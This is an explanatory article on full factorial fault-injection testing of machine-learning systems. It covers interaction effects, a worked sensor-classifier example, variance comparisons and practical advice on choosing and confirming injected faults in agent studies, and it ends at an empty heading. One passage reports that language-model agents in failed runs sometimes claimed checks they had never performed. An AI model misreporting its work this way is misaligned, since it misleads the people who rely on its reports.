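# Full factorial fault-injection tests of machine-learning systems, and how to read their interaction effects

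## What is a full factorial fault-injection test?

In a full factorial fault-injection test, the tester deliberately disturbs a machine-learning system in several ways and runs it under every combination of the disturbances. For a classifier that reads a bank of sensors, the tester might disconnect some of the sensors, add noise to the readings, and supply data from conditions that the training data did not cover. The tester can then see how much each disturbance reduces accuracy on its own, and whether those reductions stay the same when two or three disturbances occur together.

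The method combines fault injection, which comes from computer engineering, with factorial design, which comes from agricultural statistics.

### Faults, errors and failures

In a doctoral thesis on software faults, Natella defines fault injection as introducing faults into a system to evaluate its behaviour and measure how well its fault tolerance works. Testers inject faults because many of the faults that matter are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about communication faults in *When Messages Go Wrong*.

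Dependability engineering, the study of how far users can justifiably trust a system's service, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures, all of which can be called "faults" in ordinary speech. The usual definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For example, a broken cable (the fault) might put a zero where a temperature should be in a classifier's input (the error), and the classifier might then label an overheating motor as healthy (the failure).

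A fault does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and they note that many errors never reach the outside of the system. Zhou and colleagues measured something close to this by dropping, delaying or corrupting messages between language-model agents working in teams. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 89.4% had a recorded effect later in the workflow, and 80.2% ended in a failed task. In 1,457 runs, the agents completed the task despite a recorded effect.

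Which event counts as the fault depends on where the tester draws the boundary of the system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and tools. When a tool server returns an error message, the server has failed. For the agent, that failure is an external fault, which the agent may or may not tolerate.

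Machine-learning systems can also fail by responding normally but giving a wrong answer, which older software seldom did. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) counts such responses as failures, for example a text that makes no sense, along with cases where a service becomes unreachable. A tester who looked only for crashes would miss most of the damage. In the experiment of Iannillo and colleagues, agents built on the larger of two models still completed 91.1% of their runs under injected faults, and those built on the smaller one completed 95.6%. Over the same runs, the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The outcome of a fault-injection test on a machine-learning system is therefore usually a score, such as accuracy, and the tester studies how far it drops.

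### Hazards, levels, scenarios and runs

A *hazard factor*, or hazard, is a root cause of trouble that the tester sets on purpose. The term is somewhat broader than the everyday word "fault", because nothing has to be broken. For example, noise and a change in the kind of data that arrives are both hazards. Yu and colleagues include them, along with missing values and outliers, among the data faults that existing tools can inject. Robots and other systems that act in the physical world offer more places to intervene. *EAST* (2026), a proposal for testing such systems in simulation, lists the observations, task instructions, physical scene, action signals and control timing. A drop in accuracy or a timeout is never a hazard factor, because the tester measures it rather than setting it.

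A *level* is one setting of a hazard factor. For example, the share of failed sensors might have the levels 0%, 10% and 20%. The lowest level often means the hazard is absent. A *scenario*, which statisticians call a cell, is a combination of one level from each hazard factor. A *run* is one execution of the system on one task in one scenario, so a scenario normally contains many runs.

The simplest plan is the *one-at-a-time test*, which compares a clean baseline containing no hazards with scenarios that each contain one. A National Academies Press glossary describes the same approach for experiments on material mixtures. Experts choose a mixture they expect to perform well as the control, then cast and test new mixtures that each differ from it in one factor.

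A *full factorial design* contains every combination of the levels of all the factors. Yates (1937) stated in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* that the experimenter learns both the response to each factor and how changing the level of one factor alters the responses to the others. According to *Common Test Designs*, from the US Defense Department's operational test office (DOT&E), experimenters can use the design to estimate all main effects and all interactions. With three hazards that are each either absent or present, a one-at-a-time test has four scenarios and the full factorial design has eight. The difference grows quickly with more hazards or levels.

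Published studies use these terms loosely, so it helps to check which factors a given study crossed. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) combined three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency in prompts that ask a model to write code. Testing all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five models took 22,140 runs. The factors are ordinary features of a prompt rather than faults, but the design is still full factorial.

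Iannillo and colleagues injected faults in a full factorial experiment that they report as having 1,350 "cells". The experiment has 18 combinations of two models, three agent frameworks and three fault conditions, each run 75 times (25 tasks with three random seeds). The fault conditions are no injector, an injector that passes everything through unchanged, and an injector that applies a realistic mixture of faults. A tester can use this kind of design to find out whether faults hurt a small model more than a large one. Finding out whether one fault makes another worse requires varying the faults separately and testing them in combination, which this design doesn't do.

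### Where the method comes from

Researchers were testing treatments in all combinations before they had the statistics to analyse the results. In 1852 the agricultural station at Rothamsted in England laid out a barley field with mineral fertilisers in strips along its length and forms of nitrogen in strips across it, so that every mineral treatment was combined with every nitrogen treatment. Ronald Fisher, who joined Rothamsted in 1919, developed the theory. Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, traces the first published analysis-of-variance table, which included a term for the interaction between crop variety and manure, to a paper that Fisher wrote with a colleague in 1923. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, rejected as "wholly mistaken" the maxim that an experimenter should ask Nature one question at a time. Frank Yates (1935),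 in *Complex Experiments*, argued the same point with a story about two experimenters working on a new crop. One looks for the best fertiliser using a single variety, while the other looks for the best variety using a single fertiliser. If the second finds a better variety, the first has three years of results on a variety that nobody will grow, and can only hope that the new one responds to fertiliser in the same way. Testing all varieties with all levels of fertiliser would have shown them whether it does. Yates also followed Fisher in replacing the older name, "complex experimentation", with "factorial design". The method later spread to manufacturing, psychology and education.

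Engineers first injected faults physically, into hardware. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) describes probes that force extra current into a chip's pins, sockets that sit between a chip and its circuit board and falsify the signals, and heavy-ion radiation that flips bits at random places inside the chip. These methods became difficult and sometimes impossible as hardware grew more complex, so engineers turned to software that imitates hardware faults, for instance by changing a bit in memory. Later tools altered the program code itself to imitate programmers' mistakes. Companies that ran large online services began injecting faults into live systems, a practice called chaos engineering. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, traces this practice to the Simian Army, a set of tools Netflix used to cause failures. Researchers then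 applied fault injection to AI. Yu and colleagues found 160 papers and code repositories on failures and fault injection in AI systems, covering everything from the computing hardware to the finished service. By 2026 researchers were injecting faults into the tool responses that agents receive and the messages that agents send one another.

For a long time, testers injected one fault at a time. In *simFI*, Winter, Tretter and colleagues found that nearly all software fault-injection tools allowed for a single fault per run. They thought this rested on the assumption either that faults do not interact or that their interactions are too slight to matter. Neither is safe to take for granted, and ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, explicitly considers failures that result from several independent faults in combination. Testers can use a factorial design to check these assumptions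 by measuring how faults interact.

### An example with three hazards

The following example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A classifier sorts sensor readings into categories, and its accuracy is the percentage of test cases it labels correctly. The test uses three hazards, each absent or present: failed sensors (A), noise in the readings (B) and shifted inputs (C), which differ systematically from the training data. Each scenario's name lists its hazards, so AB has failed sensors and noise but no shifted inputs.

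| Scenario | Failed sensors (A) | Noise (B) | Shifted inputs (C) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | absent | absent | absent | 90 |
| A | present | absent | absent | 85 |
| B | absent | present | absent | 80 |
| C | absent | absent | present | 84 |
| AB | present | present | absent | 50 |
| AC | present | absent | present | 79 |
| BC | absent | present | present | 74 |
| ABC | present | present | present | 64 |

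In the four scenarios without C, failed sensors lower accuracy from 90% to 85% when there is no noise, a loss of 5 percentage points, and from 80% to 50% when there is noise, a loss of 30 points. Each loss is a *simple effect* of A, meaning the change that a hazard causes while the other hazards stay at stated levels. The simple effect of failed sensors is therefore six times as large with noise as without it.

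A tester who had run only the clean baseline and the single-hazard scenarios would have to guess the accuracy in AB. The obvious guess is the baseline minus both losses. Failed sensors lower accuracy by 5 points and noise lowers it by 10, so the guess is 90 − 5 − 10 = 75. This is the *additive prediction*, the accuracy to expect if each hazard lowers accuracy by the same amount with or without the other. The actual accuracy is 50, 25 points lower than predicted.

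That shortfall is the *interaction* of A and B, the amount by which the effect of one hazard changes when the other is present. With noise, sensor failure changes accuracy by 50 − 80 = −30. Without noise, it changes accuracy by 85 − 90 = −5. The difference between the two changes, written out in full, is

50 − 85 − 80 + 90 = −25.

The minus sign means that the combination is worse than the additive prediction. The clean baseline has a plus sign because it enters both comparisons. The tester can start from either hazard and get the same result. Noise lowers the score by 10 points when the sensors work and by 35 when some have failed, and the difference is again 25.

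Yates did the same calculation for a field of peas. Total yields were 317.3 with no treatment, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 on its own but only 19.6 with potash, a difference of 327.1 − 365.1 − 307.5 + 317.3 = −28.2. Yates then halved this difference to get the interaction. Some statisticians still follow that convention, so the same interaction may be half as large in one publication as in another.

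Two hazards may also have no interaction. Shifted inputs alone bring the classifier's accuracy to 84, and adding failed sensors brings it to 79, the same 5-point loss that failed sensors cause on clean data. In the last row, which adds a third hazard to AB, accuracy is 64, higher than the 50 of AB. The example includes this odd result to illustrate a *three-way interaction*, in which the interaction between two hazards changes when a third is present.

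The *main effect* of a hazard is the average of its simple effects over all settings of the other hazards. For failed sensors, it is the average of the losses they cause on clean data, with noise, with shifted inputs, and with both noise and shifted inputs. This average is a fair summary when the four losses are similar. When a hazard interacts strongly with another, as failed sensors do with noise, the average may not match the loss in any scenario.

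## What does crossing hazards reveal that testing them one at a time misses?

In the invented example, failed sensors and noise together reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%. The tester sees that figure only if the test plan includes that combination, which is one of the eight scenarios.

A one-at-a-time test measures only the clean baseline and the three single hazards, which cause drops of 5, 10 and 6 points, so the tester has to predict the results for combined hazards by adding those drops. The predictions are right for AC and BC but 25 points too high for AB, and the four measured results contain no sign of this error.

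A more careful tester might add a fifth scenario with all three hazards present, expecting it to show extra damage if the hazards make one another worse. One benchmark for language-model agents similarly includes combined as well as single hazards. The additive prediction for ABC is 90 − 5 − 10 − 6 = 69, and the classifier scores 64. With 100 test cases in the scenario, an accuracy of 64% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the tester could easily attribute the whole gap to chance and conclude that the losses roughly add up.

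| Scenario | Additive prediction (%) | Actual accuracy (%) | Plans that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 75 | 50 | Full factorial |
| AC | 79 | 79 | Full factorial |
| BC | 74 | 74 | Full factorial |
| ABC | 69 | 64 | Full factorial; single hazards plus all together |

The fifth scenario is misleading because two large effects nearly cancel. The interaction between failed sensors and noise is −25 points on normal inputs but only −5 on shifted ones (64 − 79 − 74 + 84). A real classifier might behave like this if shifted inputs triggered a safeguard that switched to a simpler model that relied less on the affected sensors.

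Of the three plans, only the full factorial design tests AB. It also shows the partial recovery in ABC, which matters for maintenance because, with all three hazards present, an engineer who corrected the shifted inputs first would lower accuracy from 64% to 50%. A plan with the single hazards and all the pairs, but without ABC, would also have shown the collapse in AB. However, a tester using those seven results would predict 44% accuracy for ABC, which is 20 points too low.

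### Hazards that hide one another

Faults in ordinary software also often hide one another. Researchers who analysed more than 65,000 program versions, each containing several faults, found that the most common interaction was for one fault to obscure the effects of another. Those faults were mistakes in program code, so the result doesn't show how sensor failures and noise will combine in a classifier. But it is a reason to distrust a reassuring result from a test that injects all the faults at once.

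Winter and colleagues measured the same thing by corrupting the values that device drivers passed to the core of the Windows CE operating system, either one at a time or two at once. In a routine that copies memory, replacing either of two values with a random one made every run fail, and more than 80% of the runs crashed the whole system. Replacing both made fewer than 10% of the runs fail, and none crashed the system. In a different routine, two corrupted values together caused more system crashes than either did alone. Whether a second fault made crashes more or less frequent depended so much on the routine that they advised examining each target separately.

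By pairing faults, Winter and colleagues also found some crash-prone routines that the corresponding single faults had missed. An older project, Ballista, had reported that injecting several invalid values at once made no significant difference to how many weaknesses testers found. Winter and colleagues suggest that the results might disagree because of differences in the interface and the kinds of fault, or because of the age of the Ballista results. Whether crossing uncovers anything new therefore seems to vary from one system to another. Winter and colleagues also warn against replacing single faults with paired ones. If a run with two faults fails, the tester can't tell whether both were necessary without running each alone.

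The same pattern appeared in a commercial AI product in March 2026, when Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug made the agent keep discarding its reasoning at every later turn, so it became forgetful. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Users without the display change still encountered the bug.

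The same account describes how an instruction to keep answers short, added to the agent's prompt in April, hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each contributed, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. But they were using a broader set of evaluations by then, so the earlier tests may have missed the problem because they measured too little. Readers can't calculate an interaction because Anthropic didn't publish scores for the separate changes and their combinations.

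### Precision for the same number of runs

Crossing hazards is also useful when they do not interact, because the tester learns the effect of each one more precisely from the same number of runs.

Suppose that the tester has *N* runs in total and that the outcome of a single run has variance σ², a measure of how much it varies by chance. In a full factorial design with two levels per hazard, sensors have failed in half of the runs and work in the other half. The main effect of sensor failure is the difference between the two averages. Each average has variance σ²/(*N*/2), so the difference has variance

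2σ²/*N* + 2σ²/*N* = 4σ²/*N*.

The same *N* runs also give the main effect of every other hazard with the same variance, because each hazard is present in half of them.

In a one-at-a-time test of *k* hazards, the tester divides the runs among *k* + 1 scenarios. If the division is equal, each scenario gets *N*/(*k* + 1) runs. The estimated effect of sensor failure is now the difference between just two scenarios, and the runs with noise or shifted inputs contribute nothing to it. Its variance is

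2(*k* + 1)σ²/*N*.

The ratio of the two variances is (*k* + 1)/2, which is 2 for three hazards and 5.5 for ten. Georgia Tech's lecture notes *Full Factorial Experiments at Two Levels* express the same ratio in runs. With three factors, a full factorial design needs 8 runs, and a one-at-a-time test needs 16 to match its precision.

For example, if a classifier is right about 80% of the time, each right-or-wrong outcome has a variance of about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 800 runs, the standard error of each effect is about 2.8 percentage points in the full factorial design and 4.0 in the one-at-a-time test. The tester can narrow this gap slightly by giving the clean baseline more of the one-at-a-time runs, since every comparison uses it. The best division of runs gives a variance of (1 + √*k*)²σ²/*N*, which for three hazards is about 7.5σ²/*N* instead of 8σ²/*N*.

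This comparison is fair only if both plans estimate the same thing, and they do not when hazards interact. The one-at-a-time test estimates how much performance an otherwise clean system loses when sensors fail, which is 5 points in the example. The main effect from the full factorial design is the average of four losses (5, 30, 5 and 10 points), which is 12.5 points. More runs would make each estimate more precise, but the two would still differ.

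The full factorial design can also give the 5-point figure, by comparing A alone with the clean baseline. But that comparison uses only two of the eight scenarios, so its variance is 16σ²/*N*, twice that of the one-at-a-time test. The efficiency argument for crossing therefore holds for average effects, or where the tester has good reason to think that interactions are negligible, but not for the effect of a hazard on a clean system. Estimates of interactions also have their own variance.

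An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. The Georgia Tech notes give results for a process with three settings, P, R and S, whose outcome is the percentage burned. With R low, raising P lowers the percentage by 9 points when S is slow and by 8 when S is fast. With R high, raising P increases it by 12 and 11 points. The main effect of P is the average of these four changes, an increase of 1.5 points. An experimenter who read only the main effect would think P hardly mattered, and one who varied P from a baseline with R low would think raising it always reduced burning.

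Medical statisticians have argued over the same choice in trials that give patients treatment A, treatment B, both or neither. Researchers can use all the patients by comparing everyone who received A with everyone who did not. *Estimands for factorial trials* points out that this comparison can be biased unless A has the same effect with and without B. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* says that researchers often make this pooled comparison for efficiency when they want to know the effect of A alone. If B is already known to work, they may instead want the effect of A in patients who also take B. The guidance asks them to state which effect they want to estimate. For the classifier, the choice depends on where it will operate. In a factory where the readings are always noisy, the relevant loss from failed sensors is 30 points, not 5 or 12.5.

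### An example from automated driving

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety methods behind BMW's first car that can drive itself in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. It includes an example that compares testing hazards one at a time with testing them in combination. Another vehicle partly blocks the lane, and a team wants to know what affects the distance at which one of the car's sensors detects it. The team considers four factors at two levels each: how far the vehicle is offset (0.5 or 1.5 metres), its angle (0 or 30 degrees), the speed of the team's own car (8 or 17 metres per second) and rain (none or 3 millimetres per hour).

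The team first tests one factor at a time. It measures the detection distance with all four factors at their low levels, then raises each factor on its own. It runs each of these five settings 20 times, for 100 runs in total. Offset and speed have clear effects, while angle and rain seem to have none.

The team then tries the full factorial design, with 6 repetitions of each of the 16 combinations, or 96 runs. It again finds effects of offset and speed, but now also finds an effect of angle and an interaction between angle and speed. The confidence intervals, which give the range of plausible values for each effect, are about 33% narrower than before, despite four fewer runs. That is close to the 35% the variance formulas above would give for these numbers of runs.

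Werling and colleagues generated the data from an equation, so the right answer is known:

*y* = 3 + *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₂*x*₃ + ε.

Here *y* is the detection distance, *x*₁ is offset, *x*₂ is angle and *x*₃ is speed. Each *x* equals −1 at the low level and +1 at the high level, and ε is random noise with variance 1. Rain does not appear because it has no effect.

The equation also shows why the one-at-a-time test fails. That test changes the angle only at low speed, where *x*₃ = −1. The two terms that contain the angle are then −2*x*₂ and +2*x*₂, which cancel. More repetitions would not have helped, because the angle has no effect at low speed. At high speed the terms add up to −4*x*₂, so turning the other vehicle from the low to the high angle reduces *y* by 8. The one-at-a-time test also measures the effect of speed only at the low angle, where raising the speed increases *y* by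 10. At the high angle, the same change increases *y* by just 2.

Because the data are simulated, the example shows that a full factorial design can recover an interaction built into the data. It is not evidence of how often real sensors behave this way, and an exact cancellation at the baseline is the worst possible case for a one-at-a-time test. The authors say they chose their examples for clarity at some cost in realism.

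### How often the combinations occur

A full factorial design gives every scenario equal weight, but some scenarios are more common than others in use. Suppose failed sensors, noise and shifted inputs each occur independently 5% of the time. The classifier then works in clean conditions 85.7% of the time (0.95³). Each hazard occurs alone 4.5% of the time, each pair occurs without the third hazard 0.24% of the time, and all three occur together 0.0125% of the time. Averaging the accuracies, weighted by each scenario's share of operating time, gives an expected accuracy of 88.9%.

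The interaction hardly affects this figure. Expected accuracy is 88.89%, and it would be 88.95% if the losses were purely additive. The collapse in AB and the small shortfall in ABC together account for the 0.06-point difference. A tester who cared only about average accuracy could have skipped the joint scenarios and reached nearly the same estimate.

The average effect of a hazard also depends on these weights. Under these conditions, failed sensors lower accuracy by 6.2 points on average. The one-at-a-time estimate of 5 is much closer to this than the main effect of 12.5, which treats noise and shifted inputs as each present half the time. *Partial factorial trials* reports a similar argument from medicine. The pooled effect of treatment A can be informative even if A and B interact, as long as the share of patients taking B in the trial matches the share in ordinary practice. A tester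 with the full factorial results can apply realistic weights afterwards and change them if conditions change.

This calculation assumes that failed sensors and noise occur independently, which may not be true. They might always occur together, for example because the same electrical fault causes both. If each still occurs 5% of the time, the additive prediction is still 88.95%, but actual expected accuracy falls to 87.75%. The interaction then lowers expected accuracy by 1.2 points, 20 times as much as when the faults were independent.

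Hazards in physical systems often share a cause. Werling and colleagues point out that rain shortens the distance at which a car detects obstacles and also makes the road slippery, so late detection tends to coincide with long braking distances. If ice or water makes the steering fail, it may also weaken the brakes that the car relies on as a backup to stop safely.

Werling and colleagues also calculate the risk for a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. The first sensor misses about 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the second about 2 and the third about 3. If the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian about 1.1 times in 100,000. But if the third sensor missed every pedestrian that the second missed, the car would fail to brake about 2 times in 1,000, roughly 180 times as often. Separate tests of each sensor would give the same results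 in both cases, because the individual miss rates would be unchanged.

Joint scenarios also matter when a rare failure can do serious harm. AB takes up 0.24% of operation, or about 21 hours a year for a classifier that runs continuously. During those hours the classifier mislabels half of its cases, whereas the additive prediction was a quarter. If a missed fault could destroy a motor or injure someone, the yearly average is the wrong measure. Winter and colleagues say of safety engineering in general that accidents often result from unlikely combinations nobody considered, and that testers tend to overlook these combinations because they are unlikely.

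Separate faults can also overlap by chance for days. InfoQ (2025) reports on three bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers and at its worst affected 16% of requests to one model. Another corrupted the same model's output during an overlapping period, and a third came from a compiler fault. Anthropic said the mixture of symptoms did not point to any single cause. The overlap confused the people looking for the bugs, but the report doesn't establish that the bugs made one another worse.

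### When one-at-a-time testing is enough

Testing hazards one at a time is better when the tester only wants to know what each hazard does to an otherwise clean system, because it measures those effects more precisely for the same number of runs. It may also be enough when each hazard alone already causes an unacceptable loss. The team then has repairs to make before it needs to know about combinations, and it will have to test again after those repairs.

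Testers can sometimes show that crossing hazards is unnecessary by calculating the worst case. In the example with independent hazards, the joint scenarios make up 0.725% of operation. If accuracy fell to zero in all of them, expected accuracy would be about 0.55 percentage points below the additive prediction. A tester who could accept that loss, and for whom all errors are about equally serious, would have no reason to run the joint scenarios. The calculation needs only the single-hazard results and a trustworthy estimate of how often the hazards coincide, which is usually the harder of the two to get.

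Knowledge of the system can also justify testing hazards one at a time, for example if two hazards affect separate components whose outputs never meet. There is also a statistical rule of thumb, named the effect hierarchy principle in the Georgia Tech notes, that effects of single factors are more likely to be important than interactions. The rule is reasonable when the tester has dozens of candidate hazards and must drop most of them. It is less reliable in a system with backups, where a second failure may do far more damage than the first because no backup is left.

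In *One-at-a-Time Plans* (1973), Daniel wrote that one-at-a-time experiments are economical when random error is small compared with the expected effects, but that interactions between pairs of factors may bias the results. He therefore proposed adding a few runs to the basic sequence, first to separate single-factor effects from interactions and then to estimate each interaction. With the classifier, a tester could run the four basic scenarios and then add AB, which would expose the 25-point shortfall. Adding AC, BC and ABC would complete the full factorial design.

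## How should hazards be chosen, injected and checked?

Crossing hazards is informative only if each hazard is a separate cause, has a sensible strength, and reaches the system. The tester therefore lists root causes, sets their levels, fixes the tasks and the outcome measure, and checks in every run that the faults reached the system.

### Listing root causes

Working through the system layer by layer makes it harder to overlook a kind of trouble. The table gives one example for each layer.

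| Layer | Root cause | How the tester sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Failed sensors | Blank a chosen share of the sensor channels |
| Model | More text than the model can handle | Add an oversized passage to its input |
| Software and tools | A broken tool | Intercept the call and return an error |
| Hardware | Corrupted memory | Flip bits in the stored model |
| People | A mistaken instruction | Swap the roles of two objects in the instruction |

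Testers usually inject faults at the boundary between two components because this doesn't require altering either one. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed interceptors between language-model agents and the tools, models, safety checks and other agents they call. The interceptors could delay a response, corrupt it or send a request to the wrong place. Some boundaries are poor choices. Zhou and colleagues left the first message of each task alone because losing it could stop the team of agents from starting work.

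Records of past failures are a good source of candidate hazards, but many of the problems in them are the system's own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed agent runs back to where they went wrong. In 42% of cases an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 26% it made something up, such as a check it had never performed. A tester can't set a bad decision as a hazard, but can set conditions that might provoke one. In 34 runs, the paper also found a second, causally independent fault that led to the failure, so combinations of faults do occur in practice.

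The tester then keeps the causes that can be set independently, meaning that one can stay fixed while another moves through all its levels. These causes may still occur together in use. Rain and slippery roads usually do, but a simulator can produce either without the other. If the tester blanks every sensor, however, no readings are left to add noise to, so the highest level of sensor failure has to be below 100%.

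### Separating causes from symptoms

A list of hazards often contains the same cause twice under different names. For example, a tester might cross "noisy sensor" with "low signal-to-noise ratio" (signal power divided by noise power). Adding noise to a sensor lowers this ratio, so the second entry is just a measurement of the first. The tester can't create the scenario with a noisy sensor and an unchanged ratio without also strengthening the signal.

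The mistake is harder to see if the tester implements both entries by adding noise. Each alone then adds one dose, and the joint scenario adds two. If the doses are independent and equally strong, the noise power doubles and the signal-to-noise ratio halves. Suppose accuracy is 90% with no noise, 80% with one dose and 60% with two. The interaction formula gives

60 − 80 − 80 + 90 = −10,

which looks like two hazards making each other worse. In fact there is one hazard, and its second dose does more damage than its first. The remedy is to treat noise as a single hazard factor and use the ratio to define its levels. The industrial test in *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (2025) has one factor for signal-to-noise ratio and another for the share of failed sensors.

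In a networked system, a fault can cause several symptoms, some of which other faults can also cause. Zhou and colleagues injected low-level network faults in 3,600 runs and recorded what the receiving agent experienced. When the fault was a fixed delay, 58.3% of runs had a late message and 41.7% had a timeout. Lost packets, varying delays and broken connections also caused timeouts. In 36.0% of all runs, the receiving agent showed none of the tracked symptoms. A tester who crossed "network delay" with "timeout" would be crossing a cause with one of its effects, so it would be better to cross delay with packet loss.

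### Choosing levels

The levels should resemble faults seen in the field. Iannillo and colleagues based their mixture of tool faults on 57,240 discussion threads from public repositories of tool servers. Of the classified failures they used, 65.6% were errors that recurred on every call until someone fixed the tool. These are shares of reported failures rather than rates of failure in operation, and people are more likely to report persistent faults. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the mixture as a stress test.

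The threads contained little information about severity, so the testers set most of the fault strengths by reasoning about the system. They delayed responses by 30 seconds because the connection timed out after 60. A delay of more than 60 seconds would have become a dropped response, which was a separate fault in their test, and a very short delay would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in speed. For the "wrong output" fault, they replaced about a third of the words, because a completely garbled response would usually fail to parse and become an "invalid output".

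Experimenters can also use existing defences to choose a hazard's level. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in a randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training. Modern graphics processors can correct single-bit memory errors, so they would often have repaired a one-bit fault before the model used the weight.

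Without field data, the tester can run a small pilot with each hazard alone at several strengths. The aim is a loss that stands out from ordinary variation but leaves plenty of performance to lose. The three hazards in the invented example cost 5, 10 and 6 points from a baseline of 90, which leaves room for combinations to do worse. If noise alone had reduced the classifier to guessing, failed sensors could hardly have lowered accuracy further, and the tester might have concluded that noise protects against sensor failure. (Hazards that cause total failure at every realistic level need separate treatment.)

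In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) tested fault probabilities from 0 to 0.5. They treated values up to 0.3 as their main range and the two higher values as a high-stress range, which keeps the extreme settings from dominating the conclusions.

### Fixing the outcome and the tasks

The tester should choose the outcome measure before the runs begin and use it in every scenario. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) uses a different pass rule for each type of fault. After a timeout, the agent must acknowledge the problem and not invent a result, and after receiving old data, it must warn that the data may be out of date. Separate rules help diagnose one fault at a time, but a factorial analysis subtracts scores in one scenario from scores in another, and the difference means nothing if the scores follow different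 rules.

Some systems need more than one outcome measure. In the robot simulations of *EAST*, 82 valid runs completed the task while breaking a safety rule, so a tester who measured only task success would have counted them as successes. Rubey and colleagues found that memory faults lowered accuracy on a set of household tasks only from 75.6% to 71.4% but increased the average amount of text the model generated by 51.3%, so the hazard would have looked mild if they had measured only accuracy. Each outcome needs its own analysis, because two hazards may interact in their effect on the amount of text generated but not in their effect on accuracy.

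Measurements must also stay reliable when a fault occurs. When a response is lost, an agent may not know whether its action took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, therefore recorded changes to the target system in a store separate from the agent's log. The tester also needs a rule for runs that never finish. Iannillo and colleagues gave them a score of zero, and reported an average loss of 60% including these runs and 57% excluding them.

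Every scenario should contain the same tasks, because otherwise differences in results may come from the tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran five applications on five inputs each, under ten fault types and a fault-free condition, for a total of 275 runs. Each faulty run could be compared with a clean run on the same input. Babu and Agrawal first confirmed that all 100 of their tasks worked without faults. Dropping tasks that fail without faults does not bias the comparison if the tester does it beforehand and uses the remaining tasks in every scenario. The results then apply only to tasks that the system can normally do.

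The injection software may itself disturb the system. Iannillo and colleagues checked this by comparing runs without their injector with runs in which it passed every message through unchanged. None of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. However, one combination of model and framework scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower on a 10-point scale, so they could not rule out a slight effect there. The pass-through condition is the better clean baseline because it differs from the faulty scenarios only in the faults.

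### Planned faults and delivered faults

A test plan lists the faults the tester intends to inject. *Exposure* is whether, and how often, an injected fault reached the system during a run. Exposure can differ from the plan because a run may end early, take another route or never use the broken component.

Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 runs with faults, but in 318 of them the fault never reached its target. *EAST* included all 74 admissible combinations of task, robot controller and fault type, and obtained valid evidence for 63. Xu first ran 500 trials on each of two operating systems, intending to lose or delay a response in each trial, but could not confirm from the logs that this had happened. Xu classified these trials as unknown, added receipts that recorded each injected fault, and ran 500 new trials on each system. The receipts confirmed every fault on Linux. On Windows, one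 trial stopped before it began, and Xu kept it in the results as unknown.

A log entry shows that the injector acted, but the fault may not have affected the run. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each faulty run with its clean counterpart to check for the expected signal. If they redirected a call to the wrong tool, for instance, that tool had to behave differently from the right one for the fault to change anything. A 15-second delay to a tool was easy to confirm, with a median increase of 15.0 seconds. The same delay to a message between agents gave differences from −3 to +26 seconds. The fault had fired in those runs, but the receiving agent's working time normally varied so much that the delay was often hidden.

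In the tool-fault study by Iannillo and colleagues, exposure to faults varied between runs even when the plan was identical. They used the injector's log to count the faults in each run. Of 450 runs assigned to the fault condition, 55 received none. In 29 the agent made no tool call, and in 26 the injector had selected an intermittent fault that never fired. The remaining 395 runs received 1,905 faults in total.

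The number of faults per run depended heavily on how the agents worked, and the tester did not set it. One framework averaged 8.6 faults and the other two averaged 2.3 and 1.8. Most runs had a permanent fault, which fired on every tool call, so agents that made more calls received more faults. Runs with permanently wrong outputs averaged 7.5 faults, while those with permanent error messages averaged 4.2. Wrong outputs looked like successes, which may have encouraged agents to keep using the tools.

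Iannillo and colleagues used a regression to predict the task-completion score from the number of faults, allowing for differences between frameworks and tasks, in the 366 completed runs that had received at least one fault. Each extra fault was associated with a score 0.06 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.12). This does not show that extra faults are harmless, because in most runs the damage began with the first tool call, and agents that kept working collected more faults while also producing more of an answer. Iannillo and colleagues conclude that exposure to any faults mattered, but that their data do not show a dose-response relationship. To estimate one, a tester would have to set the number of faults deliberately.

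### Longer tasks meet more faults

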